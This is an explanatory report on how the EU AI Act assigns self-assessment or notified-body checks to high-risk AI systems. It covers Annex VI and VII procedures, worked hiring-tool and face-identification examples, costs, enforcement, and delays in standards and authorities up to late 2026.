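# Self-assessment and third-party checks of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

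## Which high-risk AI systems need an outside check before they are sold?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its rules do not apply yet. The Act grades AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and, for a larger class called high-risk systems, sets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Before a high-risk system is sold or put into use, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. The provider is the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

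An outside organisation takes part in assessing a high-risk AI system in only two situations. The first is when the system is used for biometrics, and then only under certain conditions. The second is when the system is part of a product, such as a lift or medical device, for which EU product law already requires an independent check. A company whose software ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers assesses its own system, and the Act gives it no other option.

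### The product-safety model

The scheme comes from product safety law. Much of EU law on goods, from toys to pressure equipment, follows a 2008 template called the New Legislative Framework. The legislator writes essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. Once a standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products which follow the standard comply. If a product passes its assessment, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Public market surveillance authorities check goods already on sale and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.

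The CE marking is the company's own statement. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines it as a marking "by which a provider indicates" that its system conforms. The letters alone do not show whether anyone outside the company has examined the product. To find out, a buyer has to look beside them for the identification number of a notified body, an independent, usually private organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments.

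How much a notified body does depends on which assessment procedure, or "module", applies. Decision No 768/2008/EC, part of the 2008 framework, sets out modules under the letters A to H. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) lists sixteen, including variants. Under Module A, internal production control, the manufacturer checks its own work without any outside body. Under Module B, a notified body examines the type of product at the design stage. Module B must be combined with a module for the production stage, which can be Module C, where the manufacturer vouches that production matches the type, or Module F, which adds verification of the products. Under Module H, a notified body assesses the manufacturer's full quality assurance system, and Module H1 adds an examination of the design. The legislator chooses the modules for each product,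 and the Commission's guide to product rules, quoted by Jacobs and colleagues, recommends the least onerous ones that suit the product and its hazards.

The AI Act has two procedures of its own. Internal control, in Annex VI, follows the idea of Module A. In the Annex VII procedure, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. According to Jacobs and colleagues, this largely mirrors Module H1. For stand-alone AI, the Act therefore uses only the two ends of the range of modules.

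### The eight areas of Annex III

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official online text of the classification rule, sets out both routes. Annex III lists the uses under eight headings, and the examples here come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

| Point | Area | Example | Who assesses |
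|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance from their faces | Provider or notified body |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure | A safety component in a water or gas supply | Provider |
| 3 | Education and training | Deciding who gets a place at a university | Provider |
| 4 | Employment | Filtering job applications | Provider |
| 5 | Essential services and benefits | Credit scoring | Provider |
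| 6 | Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Provider |
| 7 | Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Provider |
| 8 | Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge apply the law to the facts | Provider |

Annex III lists particular uses within each area, so much of the software in a bank or a school falls outside it. Point 5 covers credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. Point 1, on biometrics, covers remote identification, the categorisation of people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. It excludes verification, where the software only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Point 1 still applies well beyond policing. The European Commission's draft guidance page *Biometrics* includes software that finds public figures in media archives as an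 example of remote identification.

### Which procedure applies to an Annex III system

Article 43 of the Act sets the assessment procedure for each high-risk system. Paragraphs 1 and 2, which cover the systems listed in Annex III, still have their original wording, available in the European Commission's *Article 43*.

For uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider must follow internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A company therefore cannot get an official certificate for its hiring tool under the Act. It can hire a private auditor, but the audit does not replace internal control. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. In line with the rule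 on internal control, biometrics is the only Annex III use with codes. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to bring points 2 to 8 under the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, by secondary legislation, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

For biometrics the answer turns on standards. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission may adopt where standards are missing, chooses freely between internal control and the Annex VII procedure. It must go to a notified body in any of these cases:

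- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist in place of the standards, but the provider has not applied them.
- The EU has published a standard with a restriction. The duty then extends only to the restricted part.

Under the Act, a company that sells facial recognition can assess itself if it follows the harmonised standards. Some guides wrongly say that biometric systems always need a notified body. The website inhumain.pages.dev, for instance, describes biometric identification as the only Annex III category that "requires a third-party conformity assessment". For now, the error makes little practical difference. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had come out, which covers quality management systems, according to the European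 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. A provider that had to pick a procedure today would therefore have to use Annex VII. If the missing standards come out before the rules start to apply, providers that follow them will be able to assess themselves.

A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will put the system into service. In that case, the competent market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The EU's amendment also set separate rules for systems under the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission must have a notified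 body carry it out on its behalf.

The assessment covers the system as the provider first described it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Some systems keep learning after they are sold, but the resulting changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

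### AI inside regulated products

A system must meet two conditions to fall under the product route. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The European Union narrowed both conditions in July 2026. Software used only for user assistance, convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A third-party check that a product needs solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, does not meet the second condition.

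Of the product laws listed in Annex I, Article 43 matters only for those in Section A, including the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B contains the laws on vehicles, aviation and, since July 2026, machinery. The EU is to build the AI requirements into the Section B sectors' own rules. The rules for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 43(3), as replaced by the Digital Omnibus, governs Section A. The European Commission's online copy still shows the old paragraph, with a notice that it is out of date. The provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The assessment must now also cover the provider's quality management system.

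The old paragraph brought in only the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation and testing. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body and wrote before the amendment, warned that this left a gap: a product could pass through Modules B and C without anyone examining how the company behind it deals with a system whose behaviour drifts after sale. They also feared that the Commission's proposal would create the opposite gap, since it added the quality management check but dropped the points on documentation. The adopted text closes both gaps by keeping the Annex VII points on documentation and adding those on the quality management system and its surveillance.

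Notified bodies that already work under a product law may also assess whether systems meet the AI requirements, if the authorities have verified that the bodies meet certain requirements for independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

A manufacturer does not have to use a notified body merely because its product contains AI. For example, in the tables that Jacobs and colleagues compiled, a toy maker that has applied harmonised standards uses Module A, and one that has not needs Modules B and C. If the toy has a high-risk AI safety component, the maker may keep Module A only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until such standards or specifications exist, the toy has to go to a notified body.

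Lawyers could doubt whether such a toy was high-risk, since a product that can avoid a third-party check is not, strictly, required to have one. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it was high-risk, because otherwise the condition about AI standards would never apply. The 2026 wording favours their reading. Under it, classification as high-risk "does not affect the choice" of procedure, which only makes sense if a high-risk product can still have that choice.

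Where the product law offers an exemption from third-party checks without such a condition, the AI is not classed as high-risk by this route. This applies to most custom-made medical devices, which need no notified body unless they are implants in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues complain that AI safety components in the exempt devices are therefore not subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, even when the device itself is dangerous.

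Some systems qualify as high-risk by both routes. For example, Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, and triage software may also be a medical device. Under the new paragraph 3, these systems follow the product procedure. This can replace a self-assessment with an outside check, because Annex III alone would require internal control, whereas a medical device above the lowest risk class generally needs assessment by a notified body.

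### The exemption that providers apply themselves

Before any of these procedures comes the question whether an Annex III system is high-risk at all, and the provider answers it first. Under Article 6(3) a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption is open to a system that does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
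- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The law firm Freshfields gives as an example of the first the conversion of unstructured data into structured data.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work or their reliability. A tool that puts CVs into a common format may therefore qualify, but one that scores the applicants cannot. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a hiring system into small parts. According to Freshfields, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk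 AI systems* (2026) allow only a narrow exception for genuinely separable components that do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, after the Act's 2 February deadline for the guidelines.

No authority approves the exemption in advance. The provider documents its reasoning before the system goes on sale, registers the system in an EU database, and gives the documentation to national authorities on request. In 2026 the European Union kept the registration duty but reduced the amount of information required. The provider's judgement matters a great deal because an exempt system avoids both the assessment and the high-risk requirements themselves, whereas internal control at least obliges a company to check its system against those requirements.

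### When the rules apply

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. The EU said it delayed the rules because standards were late and countries had been slow to set up national authorities.

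The rules apply to systems already on the market by the starting date only if their design changes significantly after it. This condition applies to the type and model rather than to each unit, so a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the date may keep selling the same design without new certification. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and does not change significantly could therefore stay on the market for years without any conformity assessment. However, AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not its design changes significantly.

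## What do the provider and the notified body do in each procedure?

Internal control and the Annex VII procedure both assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation against the same requirements. The quality management system is the set of written policies and procedures by which the provider designs, tests and monitors its AI, and the technical documentation is a file on the particular system. The procedures differ in who does the assessment and how far the assessor can investigate beyond this material.

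Article 17 of the Act lists thirteen things that the quality management system must cover, including testing before, during and after development, data handling, the reporting of serious incidents, and a framework for the responsibilities of managers and staff. Annex IV sets the contents of the technical documentation. The provider has to describe the system's purpose and logic, where the training data came from and how its staff labelled and cleaned them, the means of human oversight, and the test results, with dated and signed reports. It must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom customers will use it.

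The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lets smaller companies fill in a simplified documentation form, which the Commission is to draw up and notified bodies must accept. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify parts of the quality management system. The requirements for the AI system itself stay the same.

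### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, is about a hundred words long and gives the provider three tasks.

The provider begins by verifying that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum and the software company OneTrust, break this task into seven questions:

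- Is there a risk management system?
- Are the training, validation and testing data of high quality?
- Is the technical documentation there?
- Can the system record events automatically in logs?
- Is its operation transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it?
- Can people oversee it?
- Is it accurate, robust and secure against attack?

Few of these requirements can be checked with a yes or no. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but the provider defines them. A company that assesses itself therefore sets the thresholds and decides whether the system meets them.

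Finally, the provider checks that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with the documentation. This is meant to catch cases where the documentation describes a process that was not followed. Since the system is not yet in use, the provider can check only its monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for such plans, three months before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems.

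Annex VI does not require the provider to run new tests, to use assessors who did not build the system, or to write a report on the assessment. After the assessment, the provider draws up the EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It then affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and registers the system in an EU database. The provider must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

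The provider does not have to show the technical documentation to any outsider before the sale. The public can find a short description of the system, the declaration and the instructions for use in the database. However, entries on police, migration and border systems are in a closed section, and critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally. Employers and other deployers receive the instructions, which must state the system's accuracy. Market surveillance authorities can demand the full technical documentation and the data sets, and the source code if those prove insufficient. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation, but since the 2026 amendment they have to request it through the market surveillance authority. A rejected job applicant has no right under the Act to see the documentation, but Article 86 gives applicants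 a right to have the employer explain the system's role in the decision.

### The Annex VII procedure, step by step

The European Commission's official online text of *Annex VII* requires the provider to make two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the technical documentation of the AI system it wants to sell. The first application must list every AI system that the quality management system covers and include the technical documentation for each. In both, the provider declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most lenient.

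The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision. It also examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as the body's task requires, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote access. The body may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.

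The notified body can demand the trained model and its parameters (the numerical values the model learns in training) only when it needs them to assess conformity and has exhausted all other reasonable means. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. Assessors are therefore likely to work with documents, data and test results for most systems.

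If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" and can attach conditions to it. Article 44 limits the certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in products. The body can renew it after a reassessment. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Article 44 also requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. Annex VII does not stop a rejected provider from applying to another body, but Article 45 requires the body that refused the certificate to inform the others.

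A provider with a certificate still signs the declaration, registers the system and affixes the CE marking, to which it adds the notified body's number. Under point 5 of Annex VII, the notified body must then carry out periodic audits to make sure that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system. The Annex sets no interval between audits. The provider must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and the auditors may test certified systems again. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

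Annex VI has no equivalent to point 5 of Annex VII, which is the main difference between the two texts. A provider under internal control must monitor its system after sale and report serious incidents, and a market surveillance authority may inspect the system at any time. But no outside body is required to visit the provider, and the declaration of conformity has no expiry date.

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may allow a system onto the market while either procedure is still under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health.

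### Who may act as the assessor

Article 31 sets the conditions for notified bodies. A body must be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It needs permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. It may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it must have enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work.

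Besides general competence in AI, a notified body needs the right combination of the codes that the European Parliament and Council listed in Annex XIV. Three codes cover the biometric uses, which are remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Eleven more cover the product laws. Another set covers the technology, with separate codes for text processing, image and video processing, signal and audio processing, and generative AI. A body that assesses face identification would need the codes for remote identification and for images and video. To assess software that infers emotions from a voice, it would need the codes for emotion recognition and for signals and audio.

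For biometric systems used in policing, immigration and asylum, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. Under Article 74, it must be a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. The same authority therefore approves the system and must act against it later if something goes wrong.

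If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider applies to the Commission under the new Article 75(1e), and the Commission appoints the notified body. The provider pays the body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly. AI in regulated products mostly falls outside the AI Office's remit, so the rule will mainly apply to biometric systems, such as an emotion recognition tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

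### When a change requires a new assessment

Under both procedures, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if the existing customer keeps using it. The Act's preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

The procedures differ in who decides whether a change is substantial. Under internal control, the provider decides. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, including unplanned changes it has noticed. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The provider also submits planned changes to the quality management system, or to the list of systems it covers, to the body for approval.

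A customer can also become responsible for an assessment, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider under Article 25. An employer that retrains a hiring tool on its own past decisions could therefore have to carry out internal control itself. Once the high-risk rules apply, the original provider will have to help by supplying technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Authorities will be able to fine a provider that fails to help.

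### A hiring tool and a face-identification system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs. It tests the software on 2,000 past applicants whom recruiters judged suitable, half of them women. The software leaves 120 of the men and 180 of the women off the shortlist, so its error rate is 12% for men and 18% for women.

Under Annex VI, the company's own assessor would find these rates in the technical documentation. The assessor would have to check whether the training data represent the people who will apply, what the developers did to find and reduce bias, and whether the instructions for employers describe the gap. A careful assessor would also question the test, because it measures only how well the software agrees with the recruiters, who may have been biased.

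Rates for ethnic groups are harder to obtain, since ethnic origin is specially protected data. Article 4a lets the company process such data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data are not enough. The company must keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The Act sets no maximum for the gap between men and women. If the company had set a limit of five percentage points beforehand, the tool would fail the company's own test, and the company would have to improve it or justify a different limit. Only the company's management could stop the sale at this stage. After the sale, the market surveillance authority could order the company to correct or withdraw the tool.

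In a country whose law allows it, a stadium might use a system that compares the faces of people entering with photographs of banned fans. The provider might report that the system wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 visitors from one ethnic group and 5 in 1,000 from another. If 10,000 people from each group attend, stewards would receive 10 false alerts for the first group and 50 for the second.

Under Annex VII, the notified body could check how the provider arrived at these rates. If the provider had tested only 200 people from a group, a perfect score would prove little, because a system with a true error rate of 5 in 1,000 would make no mistakes in more than a third of such tests. The body could demand a larger test or run its own, with other faces and poorer light. It would also check human oversight, because Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts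 on it. If the evidence remained inadequate, the body would have to refuse the certificate, and the provider could not lawfully put the system on the market.

The notified body has a right to full access to the test sets, but Article 4a forbids other parties from accessing sensitive data processed to detect bias. These rules can conflict if the provider has labelled its test images by ethnic origin under Article 4a, because the body may need those labels to verify the error rates. The Act does not expressly settle which rule prevails.

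If the police were to use the same system, the market surveillance authority would make these checks and could refuse the certificate.

### What the standards decide

The harmonised standards determine whether the stadium system's provider could avoid the notified body. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. According to the European Parliament, the organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025.

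The standards bodies adopted the standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. Their publication of a standard does not by itself give it legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the text accurately reflects the Act, and only then submits the reference for publication in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Journal had published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

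EN 18286 gives companies a concrete framework for meeting Article 17, but it does not yet affect a biometric provider's choice of procedure, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". That choice depends on standards for the requirements on the AI system itself. In its request for the standards, the European Commission ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to Articles 9 to 15. A provider could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have no recognised standard for its data or its error rates.

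The other standards, on matters such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity, were still in development in late October. If the Commission again needs about three months for its review, they must be published by early September 2027 for biometric providers to be able to use internal control when the rules start to apply on 2 December. The Commission could instead adopt common specifications to replace the missing standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the drafting process more transparent.

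The company with the hiring tool will use internal control whether or not the standards are available. If it follows the standards, authorities will presume that the tool meets the requirements the standards cover. If it doesn't, it has to describe in its technical documentation the solutions it chose instead.

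## Why did the EU leave most Annex III systems to self-assessment?

The EU left most Annex III systems to self-assessment mainly because the Commission thought too few outside organisations knew how to audit AI. It expected public authorities to make up for this by checking systems after the sale. Even so, the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study that accompanied its proposal for the Act, states that assessment by independent notified bodies "would be more effective" than self-assessment in protecting fundamental rights.

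### From the White Paper to the adopted text

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper with its first ideas for a law on AI. The Commission wanted high-risk AI to undergo an objective assessment before sale and suggested that notified bodies could carry it out. More than 1,250 organisations and individuals commented. According to the Commission, 62% of respondents wanted a combination of checks before and after sale, 28% supported third-party assessment of high-risk AI, and 21% supported self-assessment. Businesses preferred self-assessment to an outside check. In October 2020, however, the European Parliament called for certification before sale, followed by official control.

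The Commission chose this approach in April 2021. In its impact assessment, it compared a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, mandatory rules for high-risk AI (Option 3) and mandatory rules for all AI. It preferred Option 3, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems. Under Option 3, AI in products would go through the checks that product law already required. Systems that identify people at a distance in public places would need assessment by a notified body, and providers would assess all other high-risk systems themselves.

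The European Commission had considered using one procedure for everything. It decided against internal checks for AI in products because it did not want to disrupt the independent assessment that already worked there. It preferred internal checks for the other systems because regulation was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative, and expertise in auditing AI was "just about to be accumulated". This was on the condition that authorities with adequate resources provided strong enforcement after the sale. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which introduced the proposal, made the same argument.

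The Commission also rejected a lighter scheme, in which only AI with safety risks would have needed a conformity assessment. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring tools would merely have had to document their systems and inform their customers. The Commission thought this too weak, because much of such a tool's fairness depends on how the provider designs it.

In the negotiations, neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, asked to require notified bodies for the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. For biometrics, Parliament's position of June 2023 would also have required a provider to use a notified body if it considered that the nature or purpose of its system called for one, but the final text leaves this out. The negotiators did widen the biometric exception, which now also covers emotion recognition and the categorisation of people by sensitive characteristics.

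The European Commission's *Recital 125*, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, explains the result. It says that developing third-party assessment for high-risk AI is important because these systems are complex and risky. But it limits such assessment because professional certifiers have experience in product safety, and these systems pose a different kind of risk. In other words, certifiers know how to test whether a product is safe, but not necessarily whether software discriminates. The limit is to apply "at least in an initial phase", but the recital does not say how long this phase should last.

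Biometrics became the exception because the Commission saw particularly high risks to fundamental rights in remote identification, which it also called very controversial. The 2021 plan already let providers of biometric systems assess themselves if they followed harmonised standards. The lack of expertise affected biometrics too, but requiring third-party checks in one area takes far fewer qualified assessors than requiring them for all of Annex III.

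### What the Commission expected outside checks to cost

The European Commission based its estimates on an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Item | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 per system | Extra work on data, documentation and information for users, whoever does the assessment |
| Notified body's review of the documentation | €3,000–7,500 per system | One to two and a half days of work |
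| Notified body's audit of the quality management system | €1,000–2,000 per day | The first audit; shorter ones follow every year |
| Internal control | No outside fee | The Commission treated the checks as part of development and did not price the staff time |

The Commission estimated that outside checks would cost about €100 million across the EU in 2025, assuming they covered 5% of all AI systems, mainly those in products. It expected high-risk systems to make up 5% to 15% of the market. By the same method, outside checks for every high-risk system would have cost €50 million to €450 million, compared with the €100 million to €500 million it expected companies to spend on meeting the requirements.

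These sums are probably too low. They include the documentation review but not the quality management audits, and a two-and-a-half-day review leaves the notified body little time to run its own tests. The Commission listed more expensive examples: €25,000 to €35,000 for a basic French cybersecurity certificate, and about €25,000 for the conformity assessment of a laptop. A €30,000 AI assessment would add 18% to the cost of developing the Commission's average system.

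### The case for self-assessment

A provider knows how it chose its training data, which weaknesses it found in testing and what it has changed since, while an outside assessor has to work this out from documents and tests. An independent assessor is most useful when they understand the system well enough to notice what is missing, and in 2021 few people had audited AI. A certificate from an inexperienced assessor could give employers and applicants more confidence in a hiring tool than it deserved.

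The nature of the risks also matters. The result of a lift's brake test holds in every building where the lift is installed, but whether a hiring tool treats women fairly depends partly on the job, who applies and how recruiters use the ranking. Some problems will therefore appear only in use, where an authority can find them but an assessor working before the sale cannot. The White Paper had already made this point when it called later checks especially important for fundamental rights.

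Outside assessment also takes time. Companies change software far more often than they redesign lifts, and every substantial modification requires a new assessment. If only a few notified bodies could do the work, providers would have to queue. A company that had found a bias in its tool might then have to wait before it could sell the corrected version.

Fees for third-party checks would weigh most on small firms. According to the European Commission, a business with fewer than ten employees produced an average of €69,000 in value added per year. Meeting the requirements for one system would cost 9% to 10% of that. With a notified body's review of the documentation, the share would rise to between 13% and 21%, not counting any audit of quality management. The Act requires notified bodies to consider a company's size when setting fees, which would reduce the difference but not remove it.

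Some lawyers think the Act asks too much of companies even with self-assessment. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the Digital Omnibus's changes are "more cosmetic than real".

### Control after the sale

The Commission's argument for internal checks depended on strong enforcement by market surveillance authorities. An authority can investigate on its own initiative, after a serious incident, or after a complaint, which anyone may lodge under Article 85. Providers generally have 15 days to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

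The authority can inspect the provider's premises as well as obtain the documentation and data. If it finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the provider does not act, the authority can ban the system from its national market. It can also review a provider's claim that an Annex III system is exempt, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements.

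Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to smaller companies, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to firms somewhat above the usual size limit. The maximum fine is therefore €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion and €60,000 for one with a turnover of €2 million.

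Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, if a large AI developer sells a hiring tool based on its own model, a national authority that suspects a breach must ask the AI Office to act. Under the rules adopted by the European Parliament and Council, the Office must say within four months whether it will. It can search business premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day until the company complies.

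These powers are considerable, but the European Commission expected few people to exercise them. It estimated that each member state would need the equivalent of 1 to 25 full-time staff, depending on what authorities it already had. By comparison, data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small member states and 150 to 250 in large ones.

### Notified bodies and authorities in 2025 and 2026

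Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate market surveillance authorities and the notifying authorities that designate and supervise notified bodies. The European Commission warned on its web page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it could open infringement proceedings against countries that failed to designate market surveillance authorities.

Most member states missed the deadline. Euronews (2025) reported in September that seven of the 27 had set up a single point of contact for the Act, and that Ireland, with about 15 designated authorities, was one of the few countries ready to enforce it. By 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, twelve had designated one kind or had plans or draft laws, and six had designated neither. These figures cover only formal designation and don't measure whether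 the authorities have staff who can examine an AI system.

There are no reliable figures on how many notified bodies the member states have designated under the Act, but the number is probably small. A country without a notifying authority cannot designate any. Authorities must also use the codes in Annex XIV to describe what each body may assess, and those codes became law only in July 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its Digital Omnibus proposal lists delays in designating these bodies among the problems that jeopardise the high-risk rules.

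The European Parliament and Council agreed, writing in the Omnibus that delays in producing standards and setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the rules and also made it easier for organisations to become notified bodies. An organisation that wants to assess both a type of product and the AI in it can go through a single application and assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body that already works under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act and can reuse the documents from its earlier designations.

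Existing bodies that assess products may begin assessing AI before they have a designation under the Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for one, about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply.

These reforms mostly help organisations that certify products. A laboratory that specialises in face recognition and has no designation under a product law gains little from them, although the rules for biometric systems apply eight months earlier. If the standards for these systems are still missing then, their providers will need notified bodies. The Commission had not planned for this, because in 2021 it assumed that a large set of standards would be ready within three to four years.

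The delays support the Commission's view that notified bodies were not ready. If the EU had required their checks for all Annex III systems, many providers of hiring and credit-scoring tools would probably have struggled to find a notified body by December 2027. But the Commission relied on market surveillance authorities, which many countries have also been slow to set up. The case for self-assessment is therefore weaker in practice than in theory, at least until those authorities are operating.

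The AI Office also needs more staff. The European Commission estimated that its proposal would require 53 full-time posts for the Office's new tasks, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### How the EU could change the rule

The Commission can move the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the Annex VII procedure without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission may also apply only parts of Annex VII, for example by requiring notified bodies to audit the quality management of companies that sell hiring tools, but not to examine every tool. It cannot use this power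 to exempt biometric systems from outside checks.

Before it acts, the Commission must consider how well internal control works, but there can be little evidence of this before December 2027, when providers must start using the procedure. It must also consider the capacity of notified bodies. This condition is partly circular because Annex XIV has no codes for hiring, education or credit scoring, so organisations cannot be designated for these areas and have no reason under the Act to build up the expertise. The Commission would have to add such codes by another delegated act.

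The European Parliament and Council kept the original time limit on this power. The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke the power at any time. The Commission has to report on its use of the power by about November 2028, when internal control will have been compulsory for less than a year.

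Article 112 requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether supervision needs to be more effective, and by 2 August 2029 on the Act as a whole. The second report must cover the national authorities' funding, staff and technical resources. The Commission must repeat both reviews every four years, and can propose amendments if it finds shortcomings.

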